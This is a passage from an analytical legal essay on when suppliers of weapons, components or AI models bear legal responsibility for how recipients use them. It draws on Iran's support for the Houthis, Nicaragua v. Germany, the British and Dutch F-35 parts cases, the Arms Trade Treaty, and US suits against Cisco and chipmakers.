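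State A would still be responsible for training the militia, as the United States was for training the contras, even after the militia no longer needed that training. But the victim would find it increasingly hard to prove that the training had happened.

### What followed for Iran

The Security Council did little about the Panel's finding. In February 2018 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have criticised Iran over it, and the Council renewed the embargo without that criticism, leaving enforcement to individual states. By 2025 the Panel was warning that the embargo was "totally ineffective" without their help, as the Sana'a Center's *UNSC Considers PoE Report Findings Ahead of Yemen Sanctions Vote* notes. States and companies had not answered 63 per cent of the Panel's letters.

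In November 2025 the Council turned to commercial parts, asking the Panel to report on dual-use components (parts with both civilian and military uses), according to the United Nations. Kossaify (2026), in *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile production*, reports that the Council also renewed its sanctions that month and moved to cut off supplies of these parts. In June 2026 an American ambassador told the Council that most of the restricted goods inspectors had seized came from China, according to NewsYemen's *رغم العقوبات الدولية.. إمدادات صينية تواصل الوصول إلى الحوثيين*.

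The United States also acted on its own. It has listed Iran as a state sponsor of terrorism since 1984, and it designated the Revolutionary Guards a terrorist organisation in 2019 and the Houthis in 2021. It soon withdrew the Houthi designation, then restored it in 2025. The Panel found that the restored designation hurt the Houthis. Several banks planned to move from Sana'a to Aden, which the Yemeni government holds, and the Houthis stopped collecting fees from airlines crossing their airspace.

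Sanctions on companies that buy parts for Iran were less effective. In 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned an Iranian company that had bought tens of millions of dollars' worth of drone engines and other parts. The company set up new firms in Hong Kong, which the Treasury sanctioned in February 2024. By then there were three more, which the Treasury sanctioned in 2025. The Century Foundation's researchers think the company has almost certainly replaced them since.

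### Suing a state sponsor in American courts

Foreign states are normally immune from lawsuits in American courts. In 1996 Congress made an exception for states on the government's list of sponsors of terrorism, and in 2008 it widened the remedies. Victims can claim damages for torture, hostage-taking, aircraft sabotage or extrajudicial killing, and for material support that a state's officials provided for such acts. The victim or claimant must be an American citizen, a member of the US armed forces, or an employee or contractor of the US government.

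The law defines material support as "any property, tangible or intangible, or service", and its examples include money, weapons, training and expert advice. It excludes only medicine and religious materials. Model weights, free use of a server and lessons in tuning a model would all easily fit this definition. The treaty against financing terrorism is narrower and did not cover even the Buk missile launcher.

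The claimant also does not have to prove that the sponsor controlled the attackers. In a 2004 case against Libya, the federal appeals court in Washington held that claimants need not trace a state's support to the particular act that harmed them. They must show a looser causal link, usually that the support was a substantial factor in the harm and that the harm was foreseeable. On this point, American law requires far less proof than the International Court of Justice required of Nicaragua.

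American courts have awarded plaintiffs tens of billions of dollars against Iran, but the money is hard to collect because Iran doesn't pay voluntarily and keeps few assets within American reach. Iran rarely appears in these cases, so courts hear evidence from one side and enter judgment by default. In 1998 a judge awarded about $247 million to the family of Alisa Flatow, an American student killed by a bomb on a bus in Gaza. In 2007 the same judge awarded $2.65 billion over the 1983 bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut.

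Some victims have still collected money. In 2016 the US Supreme Court let one group take about $1.75 billion in bonds belonging to Iran's central bank. Congress has also set up a compensation fund, which paid out roughly $3.3 billion in its first three rounds. Much of the fund's money comes from penalties on banks and other firms that broke American sanctions, so the sponsor may lose nothing when the fund pays a victim.

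In the blackout example, State B's citizens could use this law only if they had one of the required American connections and State A were on the list. A power cut that killed nobody would not qualify, and one that caused deaths might not either, since extrajudicial killing means deliberate killing.

### Did any of it deter the supply?

In 2017, the year before the Panel named Iran, the Houthis fired four extended-range missiles at Saudi Arabia. In a 2024 report to the UN Security Council, the Panel counted at least 134 Houthi attacks on ships since the Gaza war started and said the naval forces sent against the group had not deterred it. In July 2025 the Houthis' leader claimed more than 1,679 attacks with missiles, drones and boats since November 2023.

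These totals measure different things, and the last is a boast, but no reading of them suggests a group running short of weapons.

Attack counts are also a poor guide to the sponsor's conduct, because the Houthis attack for reasons of their own. The lull in attacks in 2022 and 2023 came with a truce. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2023) attributes the lull to regional diplomacy, including the March 2023 agreement between Iran and Saudi Arabia and talks that Oman mediated. The Houthis later paused their attacks on ships for a ceasefire in Gaza and resumed them when Israel resumed its campaign. American bombing in the spring of 2025 ended in a truce under which the Houthis stopped attacking American ships, but in July they sank two Greek-managed cargo ships.

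The weapons Iran sent are better evidence, and Iran kept sending them for years after the Panel named it. The cargo seized in June 2025 included complete missiles. Fabian Hinz of Conflict Armament Research told The Jerusalem Post that Iran had kept up a seemingly steady flow of technology and shared even some of its most advanced missiles.

Iran might have sent more weapons without sanctions, though nobody can observe that alternative. Iran did change its methods, but the Century Foundation's researchers attribute this to blockades and to the groups' need for more weapons, and teaching the Houthis to build drones left them more dangerous. In the deterrence formula, Iran's chance of being identified was already very high, but the response was mild and the gain large. Drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars make Iran's enemies fire interceptors worth millions, and every Houthi attack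 shows Iran how its designs perform against the defences it faces itself.

The response was mild until February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That war had much wider aims than stopping arms shipments to Yemen. Punishment deters an act only if the offender believes it can avoid the punishment by giving up the act, and Iran had little reason to think that abandoning the Houthis would have prevented the war.

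The early signs are that it did not end the support. In August, members of the Security Council were still pressing Iran to stop, according to Arab News' *Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia, Red Sea risk regional war* (2026). In September the Houthis captured the Red Sea port of Mocha. But the weapons that investigators examined that month may have arrived before the war, and The Jerusalem Post expects an American blockade to make new ones harder to get. If the blockade works, the drop in supply will not show that Iran was deterred. Evidence of deterrence would be Iran sending less while it could still send more.

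### AI in the weapons

There is very little public evidence of AI in Iran's weapons, and less of AI in the Houthis'. Before the 2026 war, Iran advertised drones and missiles with AI for navigation and targeting. Recorded Future found no independent confirmation that Iran had used AI on the battlefield. No public examination of an Iranian drone shot down between 28 February and 1 June 2026 had identified an AI component.

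The firmest case of AI on an Iranian-designed drone comes from Ukraine. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence took apart an upgraded Shahed attack drone that Russia had launched. It contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI models, connected to a thermal camera, which let the drone recognise a target and steer into it without satellite navigation. Russia has reportedly sent modified drones and parts back to Iran, so Iran may have such drones too, but Recorded Future treats this as plausible, not established.

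The UN Panel's list of drone parts from shipments bound for the Houthis includes flight controllers, satellite-positioning units and a thermal camera. A flight controller keeps a drone stable and flies it along a programmed route, which requires no AI. Khabar Agency's *تقرير فريق الخبراء الأممي* (2026) reports that the Panel has since found the Houthis making and assembling more weapons locally with commercial electronics. If an AI module turns up in a Houthi drone, it will probably be one of those commercial parts. Its serial number would lead investigators to Nvidia and perhaps to a reseller, but they would need other evidence to connect it to Iran.

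## German arms for Israel: what a supplying state must know

Israel is a state, not a proxy, but the case is relevant because courts had to consider what a supplier must know about how its weapons will be used before it is responsible for what the recipient does. Investigators had to trace the Houthis' missiles because Iran denied arming the group, but Germany exported openly and under licence, so the dispute was about what its officials knew, or should have known, when they approved the exports.

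Nicaragua sued Germany at the International Court of Justice on 1 March 2024, five months into the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack on Israel. Germany is Israel's second-largest arms supplier after the United States, according to Ynet's *Nicaragua accuses Germany at UN court of enabling Gaza genocide* (2026). Israel is not a party to the case and strongly denies committing genocide.

### Germany's account of its licences

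Nicaragua accused Germany of failing to prevent genocide and breaches of the laws of war, and of complicity in them. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Order of 30 April 2024*, Nicaragua pointed out that the military exports Germany authorised in 2023 were worth more than ten times those of 2022. Germany gave most of the approvals after Israel's operation had begun, so Nicaragua argued that Germany could not have been unaware of the likely use.

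Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice for an emergency order requiring Germany to suspend military aid that Israel could use for serious violations, ensure that Israel did not misuse equipment it already had, and resume funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. An arms exporter can do little about shells it has delivered, but a supplier that still runs a service for its customer can withdraw it, as Microsoft did in 2025 with some services to an Israeli intelligence unit.

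Germany defended itself largely by describing its licensing system. At least two ministries consider each application. "War weapons" need two licences and "other military equipment" needs one. For every licence, the government assesses whether there is a clear risk that the recipient would use the item in genocide, crimes against humanity or grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. The value of new licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024, and 98 per cent of the licences since the Hamas attack were for other military equipment. Germany counted only four for war weapons, of which two were for training ammunition, one for test charges and one for 3,000 portable anti-tank weapons.

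On 30 April 2024 the Court refused the emergency order by fifteen votes to one. It said only that the circumstances did not require one, without working through its usual tests. Judge Iwasawa suggested in a separate opinion that the Court likely refused because Germany's licensing system appeared robust and Nicaragua had not shown a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm.

Judge Al-Khasawneh, whom Nicaragua had appointed for the case, dissented. He noted that the anti-tank weapons were for use against an enemy that has no tanks, and that there was evidence of their use against homes in Gaza. This is a fair objection to Germany's figures, because the two licensing categories classify an item by its type, which is a poor guide to how a particular buyer will use it.

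The Court nevertheless thought it "particularly important to remind all States of their international obligations" on transferring arms to parties to a conflict, and said these obligations bound Germany in its supplies to Israel. Judge Tladi understood the refusal to rest partly on Germany's assurances about its future decisions, so Germany had to keep exercising due diligence. The Court kept the case on its list because it did not manifestly lack jurisdiction, whereas it removed Sudan's case against the Emirates.

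### Whether the case can go on without Israel

Germany suspended arms exports to Israel for a few months in 2025 and then resumed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Germany asks ICJ to throw out Nicaragua genocide case*. Anadolu's *Nikaragua, Almanya'nın Nisan 2024'ten sonra İsrail'e silah ihracatının 1,15 milyar avroyu bulduğunu* reports that Nicaragua puts individual German arms exports from April 2024 to June 2026 at about €1.15 billion.

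In September 2026 Germany objected to the case before the Court, arguing that Nicaragua had not properly tried to settle the dispute first and that much of the claim fell outside the Genocide Convention. Nicaragua's lead lawyer replied that a country with such close ties to Israel must have known, or should have known, of a serious risk of genocide. The Court was due to rule on jurisdiction before the end of the year, but a judgment on the merits would take years longer.

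Another obstacle is the Monetary Gold principle, named after a 1954 case and discussed in Longobardo (2026), *The Monetary Gold Principle and Preliminary Objections*. Under this principle, the Court will not decide a claim if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state absent from the proceedings. Vice-President Sebutinde thought in 2024 that this barred all of Nicaragua's claims, because any judgment on Germany required a judgment on Israel. Al-Khasawneh doubted that the principle could logically apply to a duty to prevent genocide.

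Under the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment on Srebrenica, a state must act to prevent genocide as soon as it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, but it breaches that duty only if genocide then happens. A court could assess what Germany knew without judging Israel, but to find that Germany breached the duty, it would have to decide whether Israel committed genocide.

A state that sponsors a militia could not rely on this principle in the same way. In the blackout example, the Court could rule on the militia's conduct without judging any absent state, as it did with the contras.

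### British and Dutch parts for the same aircraft

Britain and the Netherlands supply parts for the F-35, an American-led fighter jet that Israel flies over Gaza. Campaigners in both countries went to court to stop the supply.

In September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 export licences. It had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war, so there was a clear risk that Israel would use British equipment in serious violations. The foreign secretary called this "the only conclusion available to him". But the government exempted F-35 parts from the suspension unless it could identify them as going to Israel. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption.

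*The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (Males and Steyn, 2025) explains the British government's argument, which was about how the F-35 programme works. Partner countries send parts to assembly lines and to a shared pool of spares, which Israel can draw on as a customer. The United States owns the spares. Britain could not order the pool's operators to keep British parts from Israel, and the other partners would not agree to do so, so Britain's only option was to stop supplying everyone. The defence secretary advised that this would damage NATO and international security.

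The High Court accepted this evidence and rejected the challenge in June 2025. It held that judges should not decide whether a decision so important to national defence complied with treaties that Parliament had not made part of British law. It added that, even if judges should decide this, the government's view of those treaties was at least tenable. In November, in *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025), the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, partly because the minister had made the exemption outside the ordinary licensing criteria. No British court has therefore decided for itself whether the exemption complies with international law. *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel* (Eichner, 2026) reports that Britain has refused more than 50 further applications to export arms to Israel since the 2024 suspension, while F-35 parts remain largely exempt.

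A company that publishes model weights is in a similar position to Britain, since both add to a shared pool and cannot choose who draws on it. But Britain knew that Israel was one of the F-35 pool's roughly 20 members, while the publisher knows only that some unknown users will do harm.

The Dutch case concerned a permanent licence from 2016. After October 2023 the minister reviewed it and let exports of parts to Israel continue. Oxfam Novib and two other groups sued, and in February 2024 an appeal court ordered the exports to stop. The government argued that the minister had never been obliged to review the licence and that judges should leave ministers wide discretion over security. Its lawyers also said a ban would be meaningless because the United States would deliver the parts anyway, WorldECR (2025) reports.

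The Dutch Supreme Court's *Minister must perform reassessment of licence to export F-35 parts to Israel* (2025) explains its ruling of 3 October. Dutch export law gives effect to the Arms Trade Treaty and the EU Common Position on arms exports, neither of which requires a minister to review an existing licence when circumstances change. But a minister who does review one must apply the mandatory criteria in those rules, and must stop the exports if there is a clear risk of serious violations. The Supreme Court held that the appeal court should not have assessed the risk itself, and gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence. The government then kept its ban on direct exports, according to *Crucial victory*, a statement by PAX, one of the groups that had sued.

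The practical difference between the rulings is smaller than it appears. Males and Steyn noted that the Dutch ban did not cover parts that reach Israel through other countries, so it went no further on indirect exports than the British policy. The rulings differed because Dutch law required ministers to follow the treaty criteria once they reviewed a licence, whereas the British criteria are guidance that ministers can set aside for good reason.

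The Dutch rule also gives ministers a reason not to review licences, because a minister who never does so never has to apply the criteria. Verfassungsblog's *A Judicial Compromise* (2025) criticises the court for focusing more on the treaties' wording than on their purpose. The incentive to avoid reviews would be particularly harmful with AI, since a supplier often learns of misuse only after it has started supplying. Hugging Face could not have known about APT28 until CERT-UA published its findings.

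The claim that somebody else would supply the item anyway also comes up in debates over open models. The International Court of Justice rejected a version of it in the Srebrenica case, reasoning that several states acting together might prevent a genocide that one state could not. That reasoning works for aircraft parts, which Israel needs continually and few countries make. It is much weaker for a published model, because the recipient already has a copy that no group of states can take back.

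### Three duties and what each requires a supplier to know

The text of Article 16, the rule on complicity, requires only that the helper know the circumstances that make the act wrongful. The International Law Commission's commentary adds the requirement of intent, and also says that a supplier does not normally assume the risk of misuse. Lawyers disagree about whether near-certainty can replace intent, but general suspicion is clearly not enough. The article does not cover help to an armed group.

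The four Geneva Conventions share a first article, known as Common Article 1, in which states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. Al-Haq argued that this obliged Britain to stop supplying Israel once the risk was clear. The British government says the duty covers only people within a state's own jurisdiction. It concedes that this may be a minority view, though the United States, Canada and Israel share it. In its 2024 order, the International Court of Justice said every party to the Conventions must ensure that others comply with them, whether or not it is fighting. Germany argued that the duty does not oblige a state to withhold all military support from a country at war.

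The article does not specify how much a supplying state must know. Under Judge Cleveland's declaration, attached to the 2024 order, a state would have to find out, before it transfers arms, whether the recipient might use them for violations. She applied this to transfers to armed groups as well as to states. The 1986 judgment supports her on armed groups, since the Court relied on the same article when it condemned the CIA's manual for the contras. On the British view, the duty would usually not cover a militia abroad.

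Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty forbids a state to authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Britain reads this as requiring actual knowledge. Al-Haq argued that the article also applies if the state should have known of the risk, and the International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar view but recognises that states disagree.

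If Article 6 does not prohibit an export, Article 7 requires the exporter to assess whether the recipient could use the arms for serious violations, and to refuse if there is an "overriding risk". The British government thinks a state may weigh that risk against the benefits for peace and security. Al-Haq thought the state must refuse if violations are more likely than not. Article 11 also requires states to prevent diversion, in which arms end up with someone other than the approved recipient.

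In July 2024 British officials concluded that Israel was not committed to the laws of war, which soon led to the finding of a clear risk. They also concluded that this did not give Britain actual knowledge that Israel would use British exports in war crimes. On the British reading, the evidence was therefore enough to suspend licences but not to trigger the prohibition in Article 6. If only actual knowledge counts, a supplier has little reason to investigate, whereas Article 7 at least requires it to carry out an assessment.

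| Rule | What the supplier must know | Does it cover supply to an armed group? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 16 | The facts that make the recipient's act wrongful, probably with intent to help | No |
| Common Article 1 | No fixed level; on Cleveland's view, it must look for risks | Yes, on the International Court of Justice's reading |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | That the recipient would commit the listed crimes; whether "should have known" is enough is disputed | Yes |
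| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | The degree of risk, which it must assess | Yes, if it exports to one |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 11 | The risk of diversion | Mainly when arms reach the group through someone else |

The treaty has two other gaps that would help a sponsor. It binds only states that have joined, and Iran, Russia and the United States have not. It also regulates "international trade" in arms, and lawyers have debated whether that includes weapons a state gives away, as sponsors often do.

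### Whether a model can count as arms

The Arms Trade Treaty applies only to the items it lists. Article 2 lists eight categories of weapons, including tanks, combat aircraft, warships, missiles and small arms. Article 3 adds ammunition. Article 4 adds parts and components, but only when the exporter sends them in a form that lets the recipient assemble one of the listed weapons.

A general-purpose model fits none of these, even if an army uses it to plan attacks. Chips for a data centre do not fit either. A company that rents out compute keeps the chips, so it exports nothing that the treaty covers.

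A purpose-built targeting system comes closer to being covered by the treaty. If a firm trains a model to recognise vehicles and steer an attack drone into them, then ships it on a small computer in a kit with the rest of the drone, the model probably counts as part of the weapon, because the recipient can assemble a weapon from the kit. The argument is harder if the firm sends only the weights to an army that already has the drones, because the army could assemble them without the model. Boutin's suggestion that the treaty arguably covers AI for weapons systems is most convincing for the kit and least convincing for headquarters software that recommends buildings to bomb, because that software is not part of any weapon, even though it might do more harm than the drone.

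National and European controls go further. The EU Common Position covers military technology as well as equipment, and the EU's military list includes software specially designed for military use, but not general-purpose AI models. A targeting system could therefore need a licence in Germany or the Netherlands even if it were not "arms" under the treaty, and ministers would have to refuse it if there was a clear risk of serious violations.

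A firm that builds a targeting system knows that its customer will use it to attack people or property, which the maker of a general model may not know. But attacking a military target can be lawful, so the firm may still not know that the customer will use the system unlawfully. It would learn more if it kept working on the system during the war, for example by correcting the system's errors with records of past strikes. A supplier of a general model could learn as much by tuning the model on the same records.

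In the blackout example, the Arms Trade Treaty probably would not cover State A's model, because a program that finds weaknesses in a power grid is not part of any weapon the treaty lists.

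## Cisco and Texas Instruments: suing the firm that supplied the technology

The treaties on arms transfers bind governments, so a victim cannot use them to sue a company. But the company that made a technology is often easier to sue than the state that used it, because the company has assets and is based in a country with working courts. In the summer of 2026, American courts rejected two claims against suppliers within eight days. Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese religious movement, had sued Cisco, which makes networking equipment, over the Chinese government's surveillance of them. Ukrainians had sued Texas Instruments and other chip companies over Russian missile and drone attacks. The users in both cases were states, but a claim against the supplier works in much the same way when the user is a proxy.

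Victims who sue the firm that supplied the technology need a law that allows them to sue, proof that the firm was at fault, and proof that its fault contributed enough to their injuries. The claim against Cisco failed because no law allowed it, and the claim against Texas Instruments failed because the victims had not alleged facts connecting the company's conduct to their injuries.

### What Cisco allegedly built

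In 1999 the Chinese Communist Party outlawed Falun Gong organisations and called for a violent crackdown. It wanted a national system, the Golden Shield, to track members online, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise, so the party invited American companies to submit designs. The dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) describes what the plaintiffs say happened next.

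Cisco's chief executive met China's president and supported the project's aims. The company's brochures at Chinese trade shows advertised its services as useful for the campaign against Falun Gong. After winning contracts, Cisco's engineers in the United States built a system that analysed patterns of internet use to pick out individual members. Officials used the information while torturing members to make them renounce their beliefs, including by threatening relatives the system had identified. Cisco kept upgrading the system from San Jose and later added video surveillance with facial recognition.

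The plaintiffs sued Cisco in 2011, a trial judge dismissed the case in 2014, an appeals court revived most of it in 2023, and the Supreme Court ended it on 23 June 2026. Cisco denies wrongdoing, and no court has tested the allegations because the case never got past the question of whether the plaintiffs could sue.

If the allegations are true, Cisco did far more than sell routers to a government that misused them. Its role would be close to that of a firm in the blackout example that tuned a model on power-station software because the militia asked for help attacking power stations.

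### Why the Supreme Court stopped the case

The plaintiffs relied on two statutes. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 gives federal courts jurisdiction over foreigners' civil claims for wrongs that violate international law, but it does not specify those wrongs or itself create a right to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court allowed judges to recognise a few new rights to sue if the international rule was definite and widely accepted and recognising the claim was prudent. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 creates a right to sue an individual who "subjects" someone to torture. One plaintiff, an American citizen, used it against two Cisco executives.

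The justices held, six to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue under the 1789 statute. One of Justice Barrett's two main reasons was that claims about violations of international law almost always touch foreign policy, even when the defendant is American, because the court has to examine what a foreign government did. An appeals court judge had made this point about Cisco, saying that to hold the company liable, a court would first have to find that the Chinese Communist Party and China's security ministry broke international law. Nicaragua's case against Germany has a similar problem because Israel is not a party to it.

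Barrett's other reason was that creating rights to sue is a job for Congress. Under the Court's recent decisions, one sound reason to think Congress might hesitate is enough for judges to refuse, and in these cases foreign policy is always such a reason. The 1991 act is another, because Congress had already written a narrower remedy. The majority left alone three claims that lawyers of 1789 would have recognised, over piracy, attacks on ambassadors and breaches of safe conduct. Since the older statute gave no right to sue over torture, it could give none over helping with torture.

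The vote on the torture act was eight to one. The act does not mention aiding and abetting, and the majority read "subjects" as requiring a causal connection between the torturer and the victim, which someone a step or more removed usually lacks. Justices Jackson and Kagan agreed with the result but not that Congress must use particular words.

Justice Sotomayor dissented on both statutes. She wrote that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) also calls the decision an effective overruling. Sotomayor asked why judges may hear claims over piracy but not over torture or genocide. She cited opinions from the 1790s in which Thomas Jefferson and two attorneys general accepted suits over other wrongs, such as abducting slaves from Spanish Florida.

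She thought judges could weigh foreign policy case by case. Here, Washington had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong for years and had sanctioned Chinese officials, and China had not asked the court to drop the case, though it had done so in an earlier suit. She also answered the complaint that such suits were multiplying. A 2022 study had found only 300 in the statute's history, of which 52 succeeded. The majority noted that many plaintiffs had obtained large settlements without winning a judgment.

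Sotomayor has the better argument about this particular case, because it is hard to see what a private suit could add to Washington's own accusations. But the majority's rule does not depend on the facts of this case, so a company that designed a system for torturers is as safe from suit under the 1789 statute as one that sold them office computers. The justices did not decide that Cisco had done nothing wrong, or that helping torturers is lawful.

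### Routes that remain

Congress could pass a law that expressly covers firms that help with torture, and opponents of these suits say the decision belongs to Congress. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research institute, welcomed the ruling as perhaps the end of a long effort to use American courts against abuses abroad. Until Congress acts, the torture act does not cover companies, though according to the majority it still covers an individual who orders torture.

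The Antiterrorism Act is more promising for some victims. Since 2016 it has expressly covered anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". Only American nationals can use it, and a group that the United States has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation must have committed, planned or authorised the attack. The Houthis are on that list. *Litigation Under the Antiterrorism Act* (2026), a review by the law firm Skadden, describes a January 2026 suit in which victims of two missile attacks by Iranian groups in Iraq accuse British American Tobacco of aiding the attackers. The plaintiffs draw on the findings of a US government investigation into the company.

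Foreign firms used to escape many of these cases because they had too few ties to the United States. Skadden reports that one federal court, relying on a recent Supreme Court decision about a related statute, has taken a case against foreign companies whose American ties were fairly weak. If other courts follow it, Alibaba or DeepSeek could face such a claim over a model that a designated group used.

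Anyone can also try suing for negligence or other civil wrongs, mostly under state law, which *Cisco* did not change. *U.S. Tech Company Ubiquiti Sued for Allegedly Supplying Russia's Human Safari*, a statement by the plaintiffs' lawyers at DiCello Levitt, describes a suit that Ukrainian civilians brought in New York in August 2026. They say Ubiquiti, an American maker of wireless equipment, supplied technology that Russian drone units used to hunt people, including a firefighter and an energy worker. Their claims include aiding and abetting assault and negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person one should know will misuse it.

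### Chips in Russian missiles

On 8 July 2024 a missile hit Okhmatdyt, a large children's hospital in Kyiv. A staff member told the Kyiv Independent that colleagues had hurried back to six children who were still undergoing procedures when it exploded. She woke the next day and took three months to recover.

Victims of this and other attacks filed five suits in Dallas in December 2025, now joined as *Dmytrivina v. Texas Instruments*. The defendants are Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and Mouser Electronics, a distributor. According to UNITED24 Media's *Major US Chipmakers Face Dallas Lawsuit for Allegedly Powering Russian Missile Attacks*, the plaintiffs allege that the wreckage of Russian cruise and ballistic missiles and Iranian-made drones contained parts from the three manufacturers. They say the companies knew or should have known that middlemen were passing chips on, and failed to screen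 their distributors. One complaint, quoted in The Texas Lawbook, calls this "willful ignorance". The plaintiffs do not say that the companies wanted to arm Russia.

*Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026) reports the arguments both sides made to Judge Sidney Fitzwater in May. Tom Melsheimer, for Texas Instruments, said the plaintiffs had to show that his client's chips were in the weapons that hurt them and had got there through misconduct. Showing that the missiles contained chips was not enough, he said. Intel's lawyer argued that federal export law displaced the claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer answered that export rules tell sellers to know their customers and look for warning signs. When the judge asked how a court would know what ordinary care was, the lawyer replied, "Expert testimony and common sense."

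According to Curriden (2026), in *Judge*, Fitzwater held on 1 July that federal law did not displace the claims, so a company that must comply with export controls may also have to answer to a jury. Judges elsewhere need not follow him, but the ruling would help a plaintiff who sued an AI company subject to the same controls. He still dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in the injuries and that "without it, the harm would not have occurred".

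A plaintiff has to prove several things to meet that test. The easiest is whose chip was in the weapon, since makers mark their chips. The plaintiff must also show how the chip got there. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner says parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries in other countries, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). That chain might have started with a company's careless sale, or with an honest customer reselling surplus stock.

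Manufacturing dates can narrow down when chips were diverted. YAC News, a small outlet summarising a report by Ukrainian military intelligence, describes a drone shot down on 12 August 2026 that held an American company's timing chips dated as late as March. The newest chips went from factory to battlefield in about five months, so investigators would need to search only a few months of sales records for the diversion. UN experts used similar reasoning when they dated Houthi drone parts to after the arms embargo. Ukrainian military intelligence serves one side in the war, but investigators elsewhere could check the markings.

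The last link is the hardest to prove. The same drone held at least 98 foreign components, 76 of them from American companies. A drone may not fly without a particular part, but if one maker had screened its distributors better, Russia might have bought a similar part from another. Every maker can make this argument, and if it always succeeds, none of them is held responsible. American courts have occasionally changed the rule to address this problem. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let a woman harmed by a drug that many firms had made sue them, with each firm's liability based on its share of the market. Texas has not adopted that approach.

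More proof of carelessness would therefore not have been enough. Curriden's *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court* (2026) reports that in February Mikal Watts, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said the federal government had told Texas Instruments, Intel and AMD that their practices broke export law. If Watts is right, that is strong evidence of fault, but it does not show that lawful practices would have kept a chip out of the missile that hit the hospital.

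### How much the firm must know

The Ukrainians claimed negligence, which does not require proof that the company knew anything for certain. Claims of aiding and abetting require plaintiffs to prove more about the company's state of mind and less about causation. Two unanimous Supreme Court decisions explain how much more plaintiffs must prove about state of mind.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose after an Islamic State gunman killed a man in an Istanbul nightclub and the victim's family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under the Antiterrorism Act. The family argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove it. The Court held that the companies had not "consciously and culpably" taken part in the attack so as to help "make it succeed", words that Sotomayor later quoted against Cisco. It reasoned that failing to stop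 someone does not ordinarily count as helping them, and that the companies had treated the group like their billions of other users. Their recommendation software had matched the group's videos to viewers as it matched all other content.

The Court used a sliding scale in which the more a firm helped, the less it needs to have known about the particular attack to be liable. The plaintiff also doesn't have to trace the help to the attack as strictly as in a negligence case. The justices left open the possibility that a firm could be liable if it provided an ordinary service in an unusual way, or sold a terrorist group something so dangerous that an attack was foreseeable. They cited a wartime case in which a drug company mailed a country doctor far more morphine than any legitimate practice could use.

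In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun companies of aiding dealers who sold to traffickers. A federal law protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, but Mexico relied on an exception for companies that knowingly break the laws on gun sales. The Court accepted that the makers probably knew that some dealers broke the law. It still ruled for the companies, because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers helped with, the makers sold to every distributor on the same terms, and being indifferent to what dealers did was not the same as participating in it.

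These standards favor a firm that doesn't investigate. The American doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses this problem. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed there was a high probability that the fact was true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The Dallas complaint uses the similar phrase "willful ignorance", but failing to investigate is not enough to meet this test. The plaintiffs would need evidence such as an email in which a manager told staff not to ask where an order was going.

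### Selling access, handing over weights, renting compute

A company that sells access to a model through an API resembles the platforms in *Taamneh* as long as it gives the militia the same service as everyone else. Knowing in general that some customers are criminals would not make it an accomplice. A plaintiff might have a stronger case than in *Taamneh* because the model writes the attack code itself, whereas a recommendation system passes on other people's videos. A court would still ask what the company's staff knew. If OpenAI had left the CyberAv3ngers accounts open after its source linked them to Iran, it would have had specific knowledge of the users and a simple way to stop them, but a court might still find that it had merely failed to act.

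API suppliers have the clearest records on causation. Their logs can show exactly which lines of code the model wrote, but can also help the defence by showing how ordinary those lines were. A court could not easily find that the LAMEHUG spying would have failed without the model's commands.

A company that publishes open weights has no relationship with the militia and releases the same model to everyone, which is about as far from conscious participation as a supplier can get. Negligence in releasing a dangerous model is a separate argument, and Choi and Buytaert have already made most of it. Causation is a further obstacle if comparable models were available on the day of the attack. Giving the same weights privately to a militia, however, resembles mailing the morphine. Tuning them to order weakens the supplier's position on both participation and causation, because the training examples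 show what it knew and a model that nobody else had built is much harder to replace.

Against a company that rents out compute, a plaintiff would have to rely on the circumstances of the rental, such as a front firm with no business, payment through strangers, or a warning from a government. These would support a negligence claim if a careful company would have checked. However, the militia could probably have rented elsewhere, which is why the Dallas case failed. The plaintiff's position is stronger if the warning came during the rental, because an attack in progress might have failed if the company had cut the militia off immediately and left it to find another server.

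In the blackout example, someone whose home ventilator stopped could sue in negligence, but a shop whose only loss was two days' trade generally could not.

### Van Anraat and Lafarge

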